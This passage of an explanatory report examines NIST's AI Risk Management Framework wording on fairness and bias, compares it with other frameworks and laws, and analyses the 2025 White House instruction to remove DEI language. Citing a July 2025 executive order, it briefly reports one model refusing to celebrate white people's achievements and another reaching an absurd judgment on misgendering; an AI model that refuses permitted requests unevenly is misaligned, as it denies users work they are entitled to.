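An organization that followed all this advice would have records of the groups and metrics it chose, the metrics it rejected, its results, its limits and what it planned to do if results exceeded them. The Playbook also includes documentation questions, such as whether the system unfairly disadvantages a social group and what the organization did about it. A reviewer could use these records to repeat the tests and check whether the organization had exceeded its limits or loosened them after seeing the results.

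The reviewer could fail an organization for setting a loose limit, though, only by appealing to a law or standard outside the framework. The reviewer would also have no right to see the records. NIST suggested that organizations "collect and share" information about differences in outcomes, but did not specify with whom. The reviewer may even be an employee, since another MEASURE outcome accepts internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. NIST left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

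### Other frameworks and laws

Some of these gaps are common in AI policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, Executive Order 13960 (2020) covers federal agencies' own use of AI, while the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) addressed anyone building or using automated systems.

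Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have published technical documents on "unwanted bias". Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* in 2026.

| Text | Wording on fairness or bias | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Values include "non-discrimination and equality" and "fairness" | Not binding | Current text dates from May 2024 |
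| EU expert group's guidelines | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" | Voluntary | Still available as guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" | Binding for high-risk systems, with fines | Adopted, but high-risk duties delayed |
| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | "You should not face discrimination by algorithms" | None | Archived |
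| Executive Order 13960 | "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" | Binds federal agencies | A July 2025 order builds on it |
| ISO/IEC documents of 2021 and 2024 | "unwanted bias" | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts them | Published |
| Colorado's 2024 law | "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination | Binding statute | Replaced before it took effect |
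| Colorado's 2026 law | No general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Binding statute | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In a table of AI policy documents in its August 2022 draft, NIST matched "Fair and bias is managed" with the OECD's "Human-centered values and fairness" and with three entries for the proposed EU AI Act: "Non-discrimination", "Diversity and fairness" and "Data governance". For Executive Order 13960, it used "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", the same entry it matched with privacy and with transparency and accountability. None of these entries contains the word "bias" or a verb like "managed". The table shows which subjects overlap, but not the large differences in what each document requires.

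#### Texts that state a value

Under the OECD's principle on human rights and democratic values, organizations should respect fairness and non-discrimination, but the principle doesn't specify a test for bias. Since 2024, the OECD's accountability principle has also listed "harmful bias" among the risks that organizations should manage systematically. This wording is close to NIST's, but the OECD puts fairness and the management of bias in separate principles.

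The principles in Executive Order 13960 do not mention fairness or bias. They cover discrimination indirectly, by requiring agencies to use AI in line with the Constitution and civil rights law. An agency could break the order by discriminating illegally, but a bias that no law forbids would be hard to challenge under it.

#### Texts that set out steps against bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take "appropriate measures" against the biases they find. The Act is clearer than NIST about which biases matter, but neither sets a numerical limit.

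The larger difference is that an outside reviewer, in this case the authorities, can obtain a provider's technical documentation on request, and the provider has to keep it for ten years. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to apply to hiring software from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, has since described a delay with a "16-month runway", which fits that date. The retailer's supplier therefore probably has until then to comply.

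The ISO/IEC documents come closest to NIST's wording. "Unwanted" limits which bias is meant, as "harmful" does, and is just as vague about who decides which bias counts. ISO and IEC describe ways to "treat" unwanted bias, and in ISO's general risk vocabulary, treatment can include knowingly keeping a risk. So "managed" is ordinary language among people who write risk standards, though it puzzled several people who commented on the framework.

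#### Texts that protect people from an outcome

The *Blueprint* is written from the point of view of the person affected. It defines algorithmic discrimination as unjustified differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. It calls for testing before and during use, with the results made public whenever possible. These provisions would have satisfied many of NIST's critics, but the *Blueprint* never had legal force and is now available only in an archive of the previous administration's website.

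Colorado tried to make a similar protection binding. HR Dive, a news site for human resources managers, reported that the 2024 law required employers and other users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law also required them to assess each system every year and within 90 days of modifying it. A company that had taken reasonable care could comply even if discrimination occurred. Following NIST's framework could help a company defend itself under the law, so "managed" might have become part of a legal standard.

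The law never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

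The new law gives individuals much of the recourse that the ACLU wanted from NIST. From January 2027, a company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. After an unfavorable decision, it must explain the software's role within 30 days. People can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, though the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the software's output. The second requirement is sensible, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment closely followed biased recommendations.

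These rights help one rejected applicant at a time. An applicant who uses them would not necessarily learn that the retailer's software rejects a whole group too often, which is the sort of pattern MEASURE 2.11 is meant to find. Companies must keep records for three years, but they have no general duty under the law to compare results across groups.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the bill clarifies how fault is assigned in existing discrimination cases but creates no new private right to sue. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the bill also voids contract clauses that would make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such software.

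#### Whether any text demands the absence of bias

None of these texts requires a system to be free of all bias. The EU expert group came closest, writing that people should be "free from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation", but it limited this to unfair bias and asked developers to remove discriminatory bias during data collection "where possible". The OECD advises governments to support a research environment "free of harmful bias", but does not make that a condition for individual systems. The *Blueprint* rules out discrimination, which is narrower than bias.

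NIST's hedge is therefore common, but NIST is unusual in putting it in the name of the characteristic. The OECD and the EU expert group named fairness as a value and qualified it in the details. NIST is more candid about what an organization can deliver, but its wording gives critics less to hold the organization to. Some readers still take the wording as a promise that NIST took care not to make. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, says the characteristic means that AI systems "are free from unjustified bias and discrimination".

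## The case for removing the fairness language

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove some of the framework's language, whereas most critics of the wording had wanted the framework to demand more. The one-line instruction doesn't mention fairness or bias, so its effect on section 3.7 depends on what the White House meant by "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI), a common label for programs that try to widen the mix of people in an organization and treat them fairly.

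### The instruction and the orders around it

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Just before the instruction, the White House argued that AI will affect how people learn, work and follow the news, so developers should build it with free speech in mind and government policy should not get in the way. It added that AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It gave no separate reason for any of the three subjects. The free speech argument applies best to misinformation, because government guidance against misinformation may encourage companies to suppress lawful speech. Its connection to workforce diversity is much less obvious.

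On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". In the order, Trump called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI" and gave three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

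The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for shutting the model down. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But vendors often want to sell to the government, so Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) predicted that the policy would affect the wider industry.

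The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance exempts some models, including those that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. It expires in December 2027.

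Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed earlier, on April 23, 2025, is more relevant to hiring software. It aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible and tells agencies to give enforcement low priority. Trump argued that such liability presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, even if nobody intended to discriminate, and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race. The order could not repeal the employment statute in which Congress recognized disparate impact, so private plaintiffs can still sue under that statute.

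### What "bias" and "neutrality" mean in these texts

The July order treats bias as a political view or social goal that someone builds into a model, distorting its answers. Its neutrality requirement mostly concerns what developers do on purpose. They must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results, so a model with an openly stated political slant might comply.

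NIST's three categories of bias do not depend on intent, so the retailer's software could produce all three without anyone on the project having a political aim. The July order would probably not cover that software even if a federal agency bought it, because a model that scores job applicants from staff records is not a large language model. OMB's guidance was to include factors for agencies to consider when deciding whether to apply the order's principles to other models.

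The two meanings overlap in image generation. NIST's Generative AI Profile warned about too few women in pictures of doctors or judges, while Trump complained about a generator that changed the sex of historical figures. A developer who corrects the first problem by adding variety to every picture may cause the second. A picture of "a doctor" can accurately show many different people, but the Founding Fathers were particular men. An organization could test for both problems under MEASURE 2.11, and "harmful bias" is vague enough to cover both.

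The administration's approach also resembles NIST's in practice. It comes close to managing bias rather than eliminating it, though the bias is political instead of demographic. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) aims for outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", but the order told OMB to allow for technical limitations and give vendors latitude. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* reports that vendors must measure political bias in their models and disclose it.

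Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides little scrutiny of existing contracts. The ACLU had made much the same complaint about companies' incentives under the AI RMF.

### What the instruction would touch

NIST has repeated the instruction on its website without listing the passages it will change, so any such list is an interpretation of the text. The table sorts the relevant passages of the AI RMF 1.0 by how directly the DEI part of the instruction applies to them.

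| Passage | What NIST wrote | How the instruction applies |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 | Organizations prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" | Directly: it names DEI |
| Appendix A | Lists DEI and accessibility experts among the people who design AI | Directly: it names DEI |
| GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2, section 2, Appendix C | Teams should be demographically diverse | Probably: same idea, without the full phrase |
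| Section 3.7, first sentence | Fairness includes concerns for "equality and equity" | Unclear: it shares a word with DEI but concerns how AI treats people |
| Executive Summary | AI can worsen or reduce "inequitable" outcomes | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Section 3.7 on systemic bias | Bias can be present in institutions and society | Only if DEI has a broad meaning |
| Section 3.7 on human-cognitive bias | People bring biases to decisions about AI and to its output | Only if DEI has a broad meaning |
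| Section 3.7 on computational and statistical bias | Errors often come from unrepresentative samples | Not on any ordinary meaning of DEI |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Organizations define roles for human oversight of AI | Not at all, though it falls under GOVERN 3 |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Organizations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | Not by its wording |

If NIST removed only the explicit references to DEI, "fair – with harmful bias managed" and section 3.7 would stay as they are. NIST would have to rewrite GOVERN 3 rather than delete it, because it also introduces the outcome on human oversight. Removing "equity" throughout would take a word out of section 3.7 but leave "equality", "discrimination" and all three categories of bias.

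The July order would support much deeper cuts. It counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts when developers incorporate them into AI. Unconscious bias overlaps with NIST's human-cognitive category, and systemic racism is one form of systemic bias. If NIST used the order's definition, it might remove two of its three categories and keep only the one for errors in data and algorithms. That would undo the main change Schwartz and colleagues made to SP 1270 after the 2021 draft.

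There are good reasons to doubt that NIST has to use the order's definition. Trump wrote it for a policy on buying language models, and the Action Plan does not refer to it. Using the definition to edit the framework would also have odd results. It includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so NIST would have to delete the word "discrimination" from section 3.7, although the order objects to discrimination.

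NIST has little to delete on the other two subjects, misinformation and climate change. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework's main text doesn't contain "climate change" either, though MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The Generative AI Profile does discuss misinformation, so the White House may have had the profile in mind as well, but the instruction names only the AI RMF. It doesn't name SP 1270 either, which was still on NIST's website in May 2026 with the names of Schwartz and colleagues on it.

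### Arguments for and against deletion

GOVERN 3 is the easiest part to criticize. It asks organizations to prioritize DEI in their own workforces, which goes beyond asking whether their software treats people fairly. Many Americans object to DEI programs, and a measurement agency that endorses one side of a political dispute may lose the trust of people on the other. The White House didn't make this argument in the plan, but the argument fits the complaint about social engineering. The framework is voluntary, which weakens the charge that it imposes anything, but voluntary wording can gain legal weight, as it nearly did under Colorado's 2024 law.

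NIST wanted diverse teams because, it wrote, they share ideas and assumptions about technology more openly, which can reveal problems. A designer who uses a screen reader, for instance, would probably have noticed that the retailer's game excluded blind applicants. But NIST cited no evidence for this claim in the framework, and the example supports a mix of experience more clearly than a mix of demographics. NIST could drop "demographics" from GOVERN 3.1 and keep "disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". This would keep much of the benefit, though a company could then satisfy GOVERN 3.1 with a team that had little in common with the people its software affects.

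Section 3.7 is harder to dismiss as politics, and the April order contains the best argument against it. In the earlier example of two groups with different shares of qualified applicants, perfect software failed the four-fifths rule. An employer who feared a lawsuit might reject some qualified people or accept some unqualified ones to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. Trump's worry about racial balancing is therefore reasonable when the difference in qualifications is real and properly measured by the employer.

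Defenders of section 3.7 can answer that NIST never asked for equal rates. It described bias as "broader than demographic balance", and measuring a gap does not oblige anyone to close it with a quota. A gap can also reveal an ordinary error, such as the one researchers found in the hospital software by comparing Black and White patients. Predicting illness instead of cost would be fairer and closer to the truth, which is what the July order calls for. If NIST discouraged comparisons between groups, organizations would find fewer such errors.

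Supporters of deletion could reply that removing references to DEI would not affect accuracy testing. This is correct if NIST cuts only those references, and the two sides would then have little to disagree about in section 3.7. But also cutting the material on systemic bias would affect accuracy testing. An engineer who looked only for faults in the data might have approved the hospital software, because its error came partly from unequal access to care.

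The administration has also kept civil rights among its aims for government AI. In April 2025, an OMB memo, archived in AGORA as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". An agency can hardly do that without checking its software for discrimination. Companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe will have to examine their data for bias whatever NIST decides, so deleting the fairness language would save them little work.

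#### Whether the 2020 statute prevents deletion

The Action Plan cannot change the statute that made fairness and bias part of NIST's task. The statute also tells NIST to update the framework periodically, so its list of aspects of trustworthiness most likely also applies to revised versions. Removing both subjects entirely would be hard to reconcile with the statute.

But the statute protects section 3.7 less than its defenders might hope, because it leaves the definitions to NIST. Its instructions for the framework don't mention DEI, diverse teams or the three categories of bias. NIST could rewrite GOVERN 3 to carry out the plan's instruction and still comply with the statute. It could perhaps even define bias mainly as ideological slant, although a definition that ignored statistical error would be strange for a measurement agency. It is also unclear who could sue NIST over a voluntary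 document.

### The status of the revision in December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework, or a draft of one, by early December 2026. The 2023 text, including the phrase "fair – with harmful bias managed", therefore remains the current version.

In slides dated March 27, 2026, NIST quoted the White House's instruction and listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its coming work. On its online resource center, in a copy from August, NIST wrote that a revision was in progress and mentioned the same instruction. The DEI wording in GOVERN 3 was still online in July. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the framework, so the suggested actions for MEASURE 2.11 will probably stay in place until then.

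NIST's rules for updates should make the changes easy to find. A minor revision would become version 1.1, a major one would get a new first number, and a table would record what changed. In 2023 NIST committed to updating the framework through an "open, transparent process" to which all stakeholders could contribute, and it expected a review with formal public input by 2028. If NIST follows that approach, the public should be able to comment on any new wording for the seventh characteristic before it becomes final, although the White House's instruction does not require a comment period.

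The framework's name may change as well. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents other than statutes. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that agencies need not rewrite existing documents and that the new term covers the same systems for now. NIST renamed its AI topic page but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" there on September 30. NIST's November draft on attacks against machine learning (NIST, 2026) uses "SI" throughout its description of the systems, so a revised framework will probably use the term too.
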